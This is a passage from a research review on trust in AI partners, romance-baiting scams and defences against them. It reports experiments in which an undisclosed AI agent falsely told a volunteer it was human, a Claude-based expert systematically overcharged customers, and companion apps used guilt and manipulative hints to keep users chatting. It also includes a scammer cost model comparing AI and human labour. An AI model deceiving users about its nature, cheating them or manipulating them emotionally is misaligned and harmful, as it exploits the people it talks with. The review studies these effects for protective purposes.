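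Suspicion also changes the conversation. Hager and colleagues point out that interrogators often ask questions designed to expose a machine, so their transcripts may contain more evidence than ordinary chats do. People who aren't suspicious have little reason to test a new acquaintance, for example by typing nonsense to see the response, so d′ itself may be lower in everyday conversation.

Other differences could make people safer than the tests suggest. A wrong answer in a Turing test has few consequences, whereas a person about to send money has a reason to think harder and can ask someone else for advice. An impostor must also eventually ask for something, and a request for money gives the person evidence that a five-minute chat about hobbies does not. Only longer experiments, such as a week-long trial of romance-baiting, can show how much of this evidence people use.

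A person who could recognise every machine would still not know whom to trust. Many scammers are human, and some honest people use a language model for their messages, perhaps because they are writing in a second language. Rejecting every message that sounds machine-written would turn those people away and let human scammers through.

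## Experiments on trust in AI partners, disclosed and undisclosed

A victim of romance-baiting, unlike an interrogator in a Turing test, chats for weeks with someone they have no particular reason to doubt. Gressel and colleagues reproduced part of that experience by having volunteers text an AI agent every day for a week without telling them it was an AI. Other researchers have studied partners that people know are machines, and some have tested how labeling the partner changes people's choices.

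### A week with an undisclosed agent

The volunteers thought they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online, and nobody told them that an AI was involved. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with a person and an AI agent, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Both partners followed a friendly, platonic version of the routine that romance-baiting scammers use to build trust. The human partners worked on the study as part of their university jobs, after six hours of training. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

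Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished and rated both partners on standard questionnaires. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007), a gap that would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could be due to chance. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

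The AI persuaded ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Each volunteer received both requests, and by the usual test for paired data, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it.

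Some volunteers briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided that it was. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write the answers, and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that too. They settled their doubts by asking the partner, whose answers on this question could not be trusted.

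After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That bias may explain why the clues seemed clear afterwards, but not why so many people chose correctly, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. By the formula for paired choices in the previous section, 20 out of 22 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. Interrogators in the five-minute games did worse than that, even against ELIZA. The volunteers apparently had enough evidence to tell the two partners apart but needed to know that one was an AI, so their threshold for suspicion seems to have been too high to make full use of that evidence.

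Some of the trial's other limitations may understate how easily people are deceived, and others may overstate it. Gressel and colleagues argue that people around a university know more about technology than typical victims do, so other people may be easier to deceive. But the volunteers had joined a university study and had good reason to think their partners were harmless. The rule about daily chats also kept them in conversations that many people would have dropped, so the trial is weak evidence of how well an agent can win over a stranger who is free to ignore it.

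Installing a free app is a small commitment, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would send money. The trial also does not show that an AI can outperform real scammers, who have months of practice and often work under threat. The higher trust scores are the more reliable result, though they come from only 22 people.

### Choosing partners in mixed groups

Nobody in that trial knew about the AI in advance, so the trial cannot show how much of the trust depended on the deception. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues) compared labelled and unlabelled AI partners in a game with 675 people. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The gift tripled to 30 points, and the candidate returned an amount they had already chosen. Before choosing, the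 selector could send each candidate a question and read the answers. The groups changed every round, so candidates could not build personal reputations.

Some of the candidates were GPT-4o bots, given the rules but no advice on strategy. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. The bots also wrote longer messages, about 120 characters compared with 48 for people. Selectors therefore had a good reason to prefer bots and could easily recognise them by message length. But nobody had told them that there were bots in the game, and they chose the human 53% of the time, which is no different from chance.

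The selectors' predictions help to explain why. In groups without bots, people predicted the candidates' returns fairly accurately. In mixed groups, they noticed that candidates were often generous but attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points and bots to return about the same. Humans actually returned 9.7, and bots returned far more than predicted. The undisclosed bots had made people worse at judging other people, which benefited the less generous humans.

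In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and half the groups also saw an icon identifying the bots. With the warning alone, selectors still chose humans and bots equally often. Selectors who saw the icons favored humans at first, choosing them 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but later favored bots, choosing humans only 42% of the time in the last five. Over the whole game, selectors with icons earned 2.7 points per round less than the best possible choice would have given them, while those without icons earned 3.9 less.

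A label doesn't indicate how generous a bot is, but it lets people track the behavior of bots and humans separately. In the final round, selectors who saw labels expected 18.2 points from bots, which was close to the true figure. They still overestimated the human candidates about as much as before.

This kind of learning may be harder outside the laboratory. Selectors in the game saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they turned down, whereas people rarely find out how a rejected stranger would have treated them. The bots were also all alike and generous, and the icon would have been much less useful if half of them had been cheats. The evidence for each of the two opposite effects is also modest, since it comes from 15 groups and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

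### Cooperating with a known machine

A person may choose a machine as a partner and still treat it worse than they would a human. Economists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a version in which each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each of the 234 participants played seven games, either against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or against other people, and knew which kind of partner they had.

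| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

The AI began almost every game by cooperating and rarely defected first, but a statistical model of the participants' choices suggests that about 40% of those who could not chat followed a strategy of always defecting. This strategy earned fewer points than mutual cooperation would have, because the AI normally answered defection with defection. In a game of average length, which is five rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each. A player who always defects against a partner that cooperates first and then defects in return earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the next four, for a total of 105.

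People who defect against an AI partner may still trust it and simply see no harm in exploiting it. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Jurgis Karpus and others in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Researchers call this lower cooperation the "machine penalty".

One conversation before the game removed most of the defection, and further conversations added almost nothing, probably because the two sides agreed on a plan and the AI kept to it. The paper reports that players honoured at least 94% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine the AI's messages with the participants', and the AI made more than 90% of the conditional promises, so they are better evidence that the AI's actions matched its words than that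 people keep their promises to machines.

Participants who could chat with the AI cooperated with it slightly more than human pairs cooperated with each other. The difference was of borderline statistical significance overall, and in the last three games it shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The group that played the AI without chat was also at that second university, but a difference between students could hardly explain why cooperation with the AI was 35 percentage points higher with chat.

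The statistical model also suggests that 40% of participants who chatted before every round cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Many of the others with human partners copied their partner's last move. If this is right, talking to a reliable machine led some people to stop guarding against it. But the estimates are rough, because these strategies can be told apart only after someone has defected, and just 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection.

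### Experts who know more than their customers

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player soon finds out whether the partner has cheated. A customer of a garage or a clinic may never find out, because the expert decides both what is wrong and what to do about it. Economists call such services credence goods. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) created a market for them in which customers were equally likely to have a large or a small problem. A solution was worth 10 points to the customer. Experts could provide a full treatment, which solved both kinds of problem and cost them 6 points, or a cheap one, which solved only small problems and cost them 2. Customers who avoided the experts received 1.6 points.

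People were wary of an AI expert only when it could leave their problem unsolved. When customers had no protection against this, 66% approached a human expert, but only 44–50% approached an AI expert that earned money for a human seller. When experts had to solve the problem, 77–78% of customers approached each kind.

Their caution was justified. Most human experts were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer. The AI, a version of Claude that Erlei had told to maximise the seller's earnings, always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the full one unless the rules prevented it. The basic version charged 5 points, so customers gained 5 points if their problem was small and lost 5 if it was large, for an average of zero. They would have earned 1.6 points by staying away. The 44% who approached the AI were still too trusting, even though they knew it was a machine.

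One result resembles egg mimicry. In some markets, customers could see which treatment they had received, and experts could charge only for that treatment. Experts whose prices earned them the same profit on both treatments had no financial reason to choose the wrong one. Human experts with such prices were generally honest, so the prices were a fairly good cue to honesty. After receiving data from the human market, the AI set its prices in the same way, and customers approached it as often as human experts. But it still gave everyone the cheap treatment, so its prices were no guide to its honesty.

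Erlei then let human sellers decide whether to hand their decisions to the AI. In some markets, the AI always served the seller's interests. In others, sellers could choose its goal, for example to maximise the combined earnings of seller and customer. Customers always knew which sellers had used the AI, but only some customers could see its goal. The table gives the share of customers who approached any seller.

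| Protection for customers | AI serves the seller, goal hidden | AI serves the seller, goal shown | Seller chooses the goal, goal hidden | Seller chooses the goal, goal shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Customers can see the treatment | 71% | 58% | 68% | 83% |
| Expert must solve the problem | 79% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Showing customers a selfish goal reduced their participation, while showing them a choice of goals increased it. Without protection, the share who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11% once customers could see the goals, and the share who chose an AI that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The AI's goal influenced customers more than whether the expert was a person or a machine.

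Disclosing the AI's goal is more useful than a label that says only "AI", but it depends on the stated goal being true, as Erlei ensured it was. A fraudulent seller could display a generous goal and give the AI a different one, so customers would need someone to check. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary before people can take such statements seriously.

### Praise and agreement

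Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does not change how it talks to people. Sun and Wang asked 224 American adults to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot they knew was an AI. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and it either adopted their opinion or continued to present both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Presented both sides |
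|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral chatbot seem more authentic. People who found a chatbot authentic also tended to trust it. One participant compared the chatbot that combined praise and agreement to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him, thought it did so because he was "making good points". People seem to have noticed the flattery when it came with praise, but to have taken agreement in a neutral tone for an independent judgement.

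The effects are small, however. Participants rated the praising chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), so many may barely have noticed the difference in tone. The conversations lasted about six minutes, and most people's opinions of self-driving cars hardly changed. The study also measured authenticity and trust at the same time, so it cannot establish that one caused the other. Praise also had a benefit, because it made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which was associated with higher trust.

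Flattery that does not sound like flattery may work better for a company or a scammer who wants to influence people. Labeling the chatbot as a machine would not protect users, since everyone in this study already knew it was one.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps make emotional appeals when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held short conversations with six apps, said goodbye and recorded 200 replies from each. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were attempts to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so early, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, made no such attempts.

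GPT-4o played the user in these exchanges, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The replies came from the real apps, so the audit is reasonable evidence of what the apps produce after a short chat, but weaker evidence of how often users encounter such replies. Only 12–23% of the real conversations that the researchers examined, from Flourish and two chatbots outside the audit, included a goodbye, though people said goodbye more often in longer ones. The audit also cannot show that companies planned these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clingy character without being told to keep users online.

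De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. To measure how the companion's reply affected people, they had it answer each goodbye in one of six ways. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages sent | Extra seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
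| A refusal to let the user go | 1.6 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.5 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the more controlling replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Many were just being polite. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75% of these, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied courteously. One person replied to a companion that had "grabbed" them by the arm by offering to talk again after eight that evening.

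Part of this effect may have nothing to do with manipulation, because "one more thing" invites an answer in a way that a polite farewell doesn't. The experiment had no harmless question for comparison. The extra time was also short, averaging less than a minute and a half. In a later experiment in the same paper, such replies made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that relies on them could lose customers.

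According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas has since proposed that attachment science best explains people's bonds with these apps. He describes AI companions as "hyper attachment and caregiving targets", which brings to mind the cuckoo chick's exaggerated begging. But in the goodbye experiment, the companion's plea that it needed the user had the weakest effect of the five, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. An appeal for care may need a longer relationship to work than the experiment's 15 minutes of chat.

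### When disclosure lowers trust

Only two of these comparisons isolate the effect of disclosure. Jiang and colleagues varied whether people saw labels, and Erlei varied whether they saw the AI's goal, while the machines behaved the same way. The comparisons between human and AI partners in the prisoner's dilemma and in Erlei's first markets are less direct because the partner's behaviour changed along with its identity. The studies of flattery and goodbyes lacked a group that believed it was talking to a person, and no group in the week-long trial knew about the AI.

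The threshold model helps explain the results. People who see a label know what kind of partner they have, but not whether it will treat them well. They then rely on their existing beliefs about machines, which affect their estimate of p, and on how much they could lose (B).

Disclosure lowers trust when people expect little from machines and have not yet had a chance to learn otherwise, as in the first rounds of the partner-choice game. Erlei cites a similar finding by Fabian Dvorak and others, who found less trust, cooperation and fairness in economic games when they told people that the other player was GPT. Anwar and Georgalos mention a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people felt less heard by a reply when they knew that an AI had written it. People also become less trusting when the disclosure reveals that the machine works against their interests.

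Disclosure has little effect when the machine can do little harm, as when Erlei's experts had to solve the problem. It can increase trust if people have seen the machines behave well, or if it reveals a shared goal. A requirement to disclose AI would therefore probably reduce trust in new services more than in familiar ones, at least until people had some experience with the new ones.

These games may understate the effect disclosure would have on romance-baiting. A selector who wants points has no reason to care whether the points come from a person, but someone who believes they have found a friend or romantic partner has reason to care whether that partner is human. After the week-long trial, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But users of companion apps become attached to characters they know are artificial, so disclosure would not necessarily end every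 romance-baiting relationship. An experiment could test this by telling half of the volunteers midway through the week that they were talking to an AI, before it asked them for anything.

### People who know and stay

Some birds recognise a foreign egg and keep it. Blackbirds, for example, single out a heavy egg by touch but leave it in the nest. The goodbye experiment is the closest human match. Its participants knew that the companion was a machine, and most of those who went on chatting had said twice that they were leaving. Recognition is not enough in either case, because the blackbird also needs the strength to remove the egg and the person must be willing to seem rude by ending the chat.

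Erlei's customers avoided an expert they knew was a machine more when it could do more harm. Similarly, Daurian redstarts were more likely to eject an egg they had recognised as foreign when the risk of parasitism was high, though they were responding to how common parasites were rather than to how much harm one could do. The threshold model predicts both responses.

The volunteers in the week-long trial fit the comparison with host birds less well. They examined a suspicious partner more closely, as a warbler does when it pecks at an odd egg, but most became convinced that the partner was genuine. Unlike an egg, a conversational agent can answer the question that would expose it.

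The partner-choice game has no equivalent among cuckoo hosts. A warbler gains nothing from a cuckoo's egg, so if it keeps one it has recognised, it can only be avoiding a greater loss. People who chose labelled bots in the later rounds earned more as a result, so they were more like the reef fish that gain from visiting a cleaner wrasse.

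## What scam operations and crime reports show

Experiments can show that a language model can win people's trust, but not how often criminals use one. The evidence on that comes from people who have worked in scam compounds and from victims' reports.

### Inside the compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations and five scam victims. They found the insiders through charities, trafficking-survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and the scam victims through a Chinese peer-support group. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

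Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages called hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop the unpromising ones. In the line, they chat with the remaining targets for weeks or months and gradually bring up investing. In the sinker, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to deposit money on a fake trading website. They often allow a small withdrawal to make the profits look real, and press for larger sums. When the victim tries to take out more, they invent fees or freeze the account. One worker had heard that a replica trading website costs little more than $200.

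One victim had long refused to invest. The scammer praised this caution and suggested helping to manage his account instead, which seemed a smaller step.

In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and line stages of the scams, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations. The researchers based this figure on insiders' accounts, including floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. They conclude that most of the labour in these scams is suitable for automation. However, the figure covers only one division, and the researchers identified more than 500 suspected compounds in four countries.

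From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Most also described synthetic media, such as face swaps during short video calls. Fewer than 35% mentioned trials of more automated methods, such as generating many versions of a "wrong number" text or helping one worker chat with several victims at once.

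No one reported an AI running the whole line stage or an entire scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

These interviews are good evidence of how the work is organised. For example, 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between staff. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is, because charities and survivor networks mostly reach people who have got out, and several of those people may have worked in the same compound. The same answers from a random sample of 34 insiders would make it almost certain that more than 90% of compound workers use ChatGPT, but this sample can't support that estimate.

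The interviews would also tend to miss full automation. An operation that no longer needed trafficked workers would leave no survivors to interview, and low-level workers elsewhere may not know what their syndicate's software team is testing. The interviews ended in 2025, so they don't cover what operators have done with newer models.

### What victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It counts a complaint as AI-related if the complaint refers to AI.

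| | All complaints | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Losses to confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Investment fraud involves especially large losses and makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints, so the higher average does not show that AI makes a scam more lucrative. Among confidence and romance complaints, the AI-related ones involved smaller losses on average, about $30,000 compared with $40,000.

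The AI label can also include scams in which no AI deceived anyone. For example, a victim who bought a worthless "AI trading program" would probably mention AI in the complaint. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime leaves out about 40% of the AI-related complaints, so the shares for investment and romance fraud may be too low.

The $929 million is a poor measure of romance-baiting. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may record a romance that ended in a fake investment as investment fraud. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams and says most of them are run by criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. The romance category also includes calls from people posing as relatives in trouble, some of which use cloned voices.

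Other counts differ widely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from other organisations. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Number in 2025 | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime | 1.0 million | $20.9 billion |
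| FTC | Fraud reports from consumers | 3 million | $15.9 billion |
| Gallup | Adults who say a scammer deceived them out of money | About 15 million | $68 billion |

These figures can't be added together because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FBI's total is still higher, probably in part because it includes crimes against businesses, such as $3 billion lost to fraudulent emails requesting payments. For romance scams, the FTC's figure is higher. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* puts it at $1.16 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which exceeds the FBI's total for the full year.

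US federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are, according to *Consumer Protection*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (Bagdoyan, 2026). Gallup counts only cases where someone lost money through deception, while the FBI also counts harassment, ransomware and data breaches.

In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The figure was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so official data overrepresent expensive scams.

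Estimates that try to correct for unreported scams vary widely. Gallup's could plausibly range from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses greatly affect the average. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. For people aged 60 and over, its estimates for that year range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

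### Why victims may not know that AI was involved

Gallup also asked 472 people whose households had lost money to a scam whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said it had. Results for this group have a margin of error of up to 5.2 percentage points.

The 12% is much higher than the FBI's 2.2%, partly because Gallup asked everyone about AI, while the FBI counts only complaints that mention it. The FBI's total also includes many crimes that are not scams. But even if all the AI-related complaints were among the 452,868 that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud, they would be only 4.9% of those.

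Neither figure measures how often scammers use AI. When a worker pastes in a reply that ChatGPT has translated, the victim sees only a fluent message from a familiar account. A strange-looking video call is easier to notice. In the week-long trial, most volunteers did not realise they were chatting with an AI until the researchers told them. Victims can also blame AI for a convincing fake that a person made.

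Suppose that scammers used AI in a share a of scams. Let h be the chance that a victim of one of these scams says that AI was involved, and f the chance that a victim of any other scam says so. The share of victims who report AI is then

r = ah + (1 − a)f,

which gives a = (r − f)/(h − f). The table applies this to Gallup's 12%, using invented values for h and f.

| AI scams that victims recognise (h) | Other scams that victims attribute to AI (f) | True share of scams with AI (a) |
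|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |

Gallup did not measure h or f, so its survey is compatible with a true share well above or somewhat below 12%.

Losses in AI-related investment complaints are much smaller than total investment losses, and the FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap does not prove it, since many scammers may not have used AI.

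The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both this figure and the $148 billion are about seven times the FBI's. Scaling up both official figures by the same multiplier allows for victims who did not report a scam, but not for those who reported one without knowing that AI was involved.

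Gallup's 12% and the finding that all 34 insiders used ChatGPT can both be right. Romance-baiting involves weeks of conversation, often in a language the worker does not speak well. Many of the scams in Gallup's survey involved little conversation, and 17% began with a purchase on a website.

### How common impostors are

None of these sources measures p, the prevalence of impostors, because they do not count honest messages and calls.

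Surveys show that scam attempts are common. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said they experienced at least one a day. A poll described in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) found that most Americans experienced at least one a day. But people can count only the attempts they notice, so these figures leave out the most convincing fakes and may include honest messages that looked suspicious.

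The prevalence also depends on which messages one includes. Suppose someone gets 50 messages and calls a day, five of them from unknown senders, and one of those five is a scam. Scams then make up 2% of all messages and calls, and 20% of those from unknown senders. If scammers use AI in 10% to 60% of attempts, AI-assisted scams make up 0.2% to 1.2% of the total, or 2% to 12% of those from unknown senders. The highest figure is 60 times the lowest. Even this range assumes that AI is as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, which nobody has shown.

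In the earlier worked example, a person with no useful cue should have rejected every stranger once impostors exceeded 0.5%. For people who get scam attempts every day, the share of impostors, p, is probably well above that in messages from unknown senders. It is probably much lower in messages from known contacts, but not zero. One woman told Gallup that she had sent $60 to a friend whose account a scammer had taken over.

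But the example may exaggerate the danger of replying. It uses a loss of $10,000 for trusting an impostor, while the average victim in Gallup's survey lost $4,371 and most people who answer a scam text presumably lose nothing. If this loss, B, is lower, impostors must be more common before it makes sense to ignore everyone.

Gallup's figures also suggest that roughly one scam attempt in 2,600 succeeds. This assumes that 41% of American adults get one attempt a day, or about 40 billion attempts a year, and that about 15 million people fall victim. The average attempt then brings in about $1.70. The true success rate for messages and calls is probably lower, because many people get more than one attempt a day and some victims found the scam themselves while shopping online. But a scammer can profit from a few cents per attempt if sending a message costs almost nothing.

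### Choosing whom to pursue

Weeks of conversation take more work than a first message, so scammers try to spend that time on people who are likely to pay. One worker told Gressel and colleagues that staff had to find out a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers looked for people who had money and seemed lonely, and dropped those who replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

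A scammer therefore faces a problem much like the warbler's, because people who will eventually pay can look like people who never will. Let v be the share of people replying who would pay, L the average amount they would lose, and K the cost of a full conversation. The scammer should continue with someone if their behaviour is more common among payers than among non-payers by a factor of at least

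(1 − v)K/(v(L − K)).

This is the host's rule for rejecting a mimic, with the scammer's payoffs in place of the host's. By the earlier estimates, four weeks of chat cost about $70 with a worker paid $2 an hour and $3.60 with the cheapest model. Suppose that 1% of people who reply would pay, losing $5,000 on average. A scammer using the worker should continue only if the person's behaviour is at least 1.4 times as common among payers as among non-payers, while one using the model should continue even if it is only a fourteenth as common.

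The next table compares the profit from continuing with everyone to the profit from using a filter that keeps 80% of those who would pay and 10% of those who would not. For simplicity, we assume the filter costs nothing to apply.

| | Worker at $70 per conversation | Model at $3.60 per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with everyone who replies | −$20 per person | $46 per person |
| Continue only with those who pass the filter | $33 per person | $40 per person |

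Filtering turns a loss into a profit when a worker handles the conversations, but it reduces profit when a model does, because the payers wrongly dropped would have brought in more than the skipped conversations would have cost. In this example, filtering is worthwhile only if a conversation costs more than about $11.

Cheap conversation could therefore expose people whom scammers now ignore. With the worker, a target who has a 1% chance of paying is worth pursuing only if the likely payment exceeds $7,000. With the model, the threshold falls to $360, below the median loss of $500 in Gallup's survey. People with little money would become worthwhile targets, and expressing doubt would no longer be a good way to make a scammer give up.

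The change may be smaller in practice. Four weeks with the most expensive model would cost at least $36, so filtering would still be worthwhile. Operators also need accounts, and Gressel and colleagues report that setting up a profile often requires identity documents costing $70 to $100. If each account can contact only a limited number of people before the platform blocks it, operators still have a reason to choose their targets carefully.

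The number of skilled staff also limits syndicates. Insiders said that syndicates leave the sinker to senior specialists because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. If models handled the earlier stages, many more targets would reach the sinker, including people who enjoy the conversation but would never invest. Operators would then have to filter targets just before handing them to a specialist, when weeks of conversation could have revealed their savings, their doubts and how they respond to small requests.

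## Trials of defences people can use themselves

People can learn to spot fakes, act on warnings, or check a partner's identity in a way that doesn't depend on how the partner writes or sounds. These defences do little to make impostors rarer, so in the threshold model they help only if they raise d′ or lower B or C. Much of the training that researchers have tested does neither and only makes people more suspicious.

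### Better judgement or more suspicion

In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) tested common anti-fraud tips on 1,000 people in Kenya. Each person judged two blocks of text messages, each with four scams and two genuine messages from banks or phone companies. Between the blocks, half the people read about warning signs such as typos, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN.

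In the second block, people without tips recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised the first figure to about 77% and lowered the second to about 62%. With equal spreads,

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) + z(share of genuine items accepted),

where z(s) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share s of the curve below it. That gives a d′ of about 1.05 without the tips and 1.04 with them. The threshold moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, and people became no better at telling the messages apart. They did become more confident. The extra mistakes came mainly from genuine messages that happened to contain one of the warning signs.

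More suspicion can still help. If trusting a scam costs $10,000 and ignoring a genuine message costs $50, as in the earlier example, these tips reduce the average loss if more than about 0.56% of messages are scams. They help people who underestimate how common scams are, but would increase the average loss for someone whose threshold for suspicion was already right.

As with the egg experiments, a trial that counts only the fakes people catch can't show whether they have become better at spotting fakes or more suspicious of everything. In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies found that the game reduced belief in false posts. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that when four student teams repeated one of these studies with more true posts, the game reduced belief in true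 posts as much as in false ones, or nearly as much.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, use a more thorough test. People rate each item on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers treat every point as a possible threshold for accepting an item, and plot the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted at each threshold. Greater suspicion moves people along the same curve, whereas better judgement bends the curve towards the corner where people accept every true item and no false ones.

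Even this method can mislead if the test headlines differ before and after. An Indian trial of the game Bad News with 1,002 people seemed to show a real improvement, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards. Seabrooke and her co-authors gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines, swapping the two sets for about half, and found no clear change in either judgement or suspicion. The improvement in the original trial may have appeared because the later headlines were easier.

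### Training that did improve judgement

Some training passes these tests. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts on 40 images before and 40 after a half-hour lesson on typical flaws in AI-generated pictures, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. Accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, mainly because the analysts recognised more of the real photographs. Their d′ rose by 0.36, with no clear shift in their threshold.

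Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in the opposite order, so easier images can't explain the gain. But all of them took the lesson, so practice on the first 40 images may also have helped. In earlier work, training people to spot fake faces had less clear benefits. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, people caught nearly 20 percentage points more fakes but recognised 5 points fewer real faces.

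In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. A person had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4o the other, so being more suspicious overall couldn't raise anyone's score. People who learned the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time (d′ of about 0.55), compared with 55.4% (d′ of about 0.19) for those who didn't. Nobody explained what to look for. People without feedback did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below chance on those answers.

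But people rarely get such feedback in ordinary life. The skill also may not carry over to other models, because all the AI passages came from one 2024 model given one instruction.

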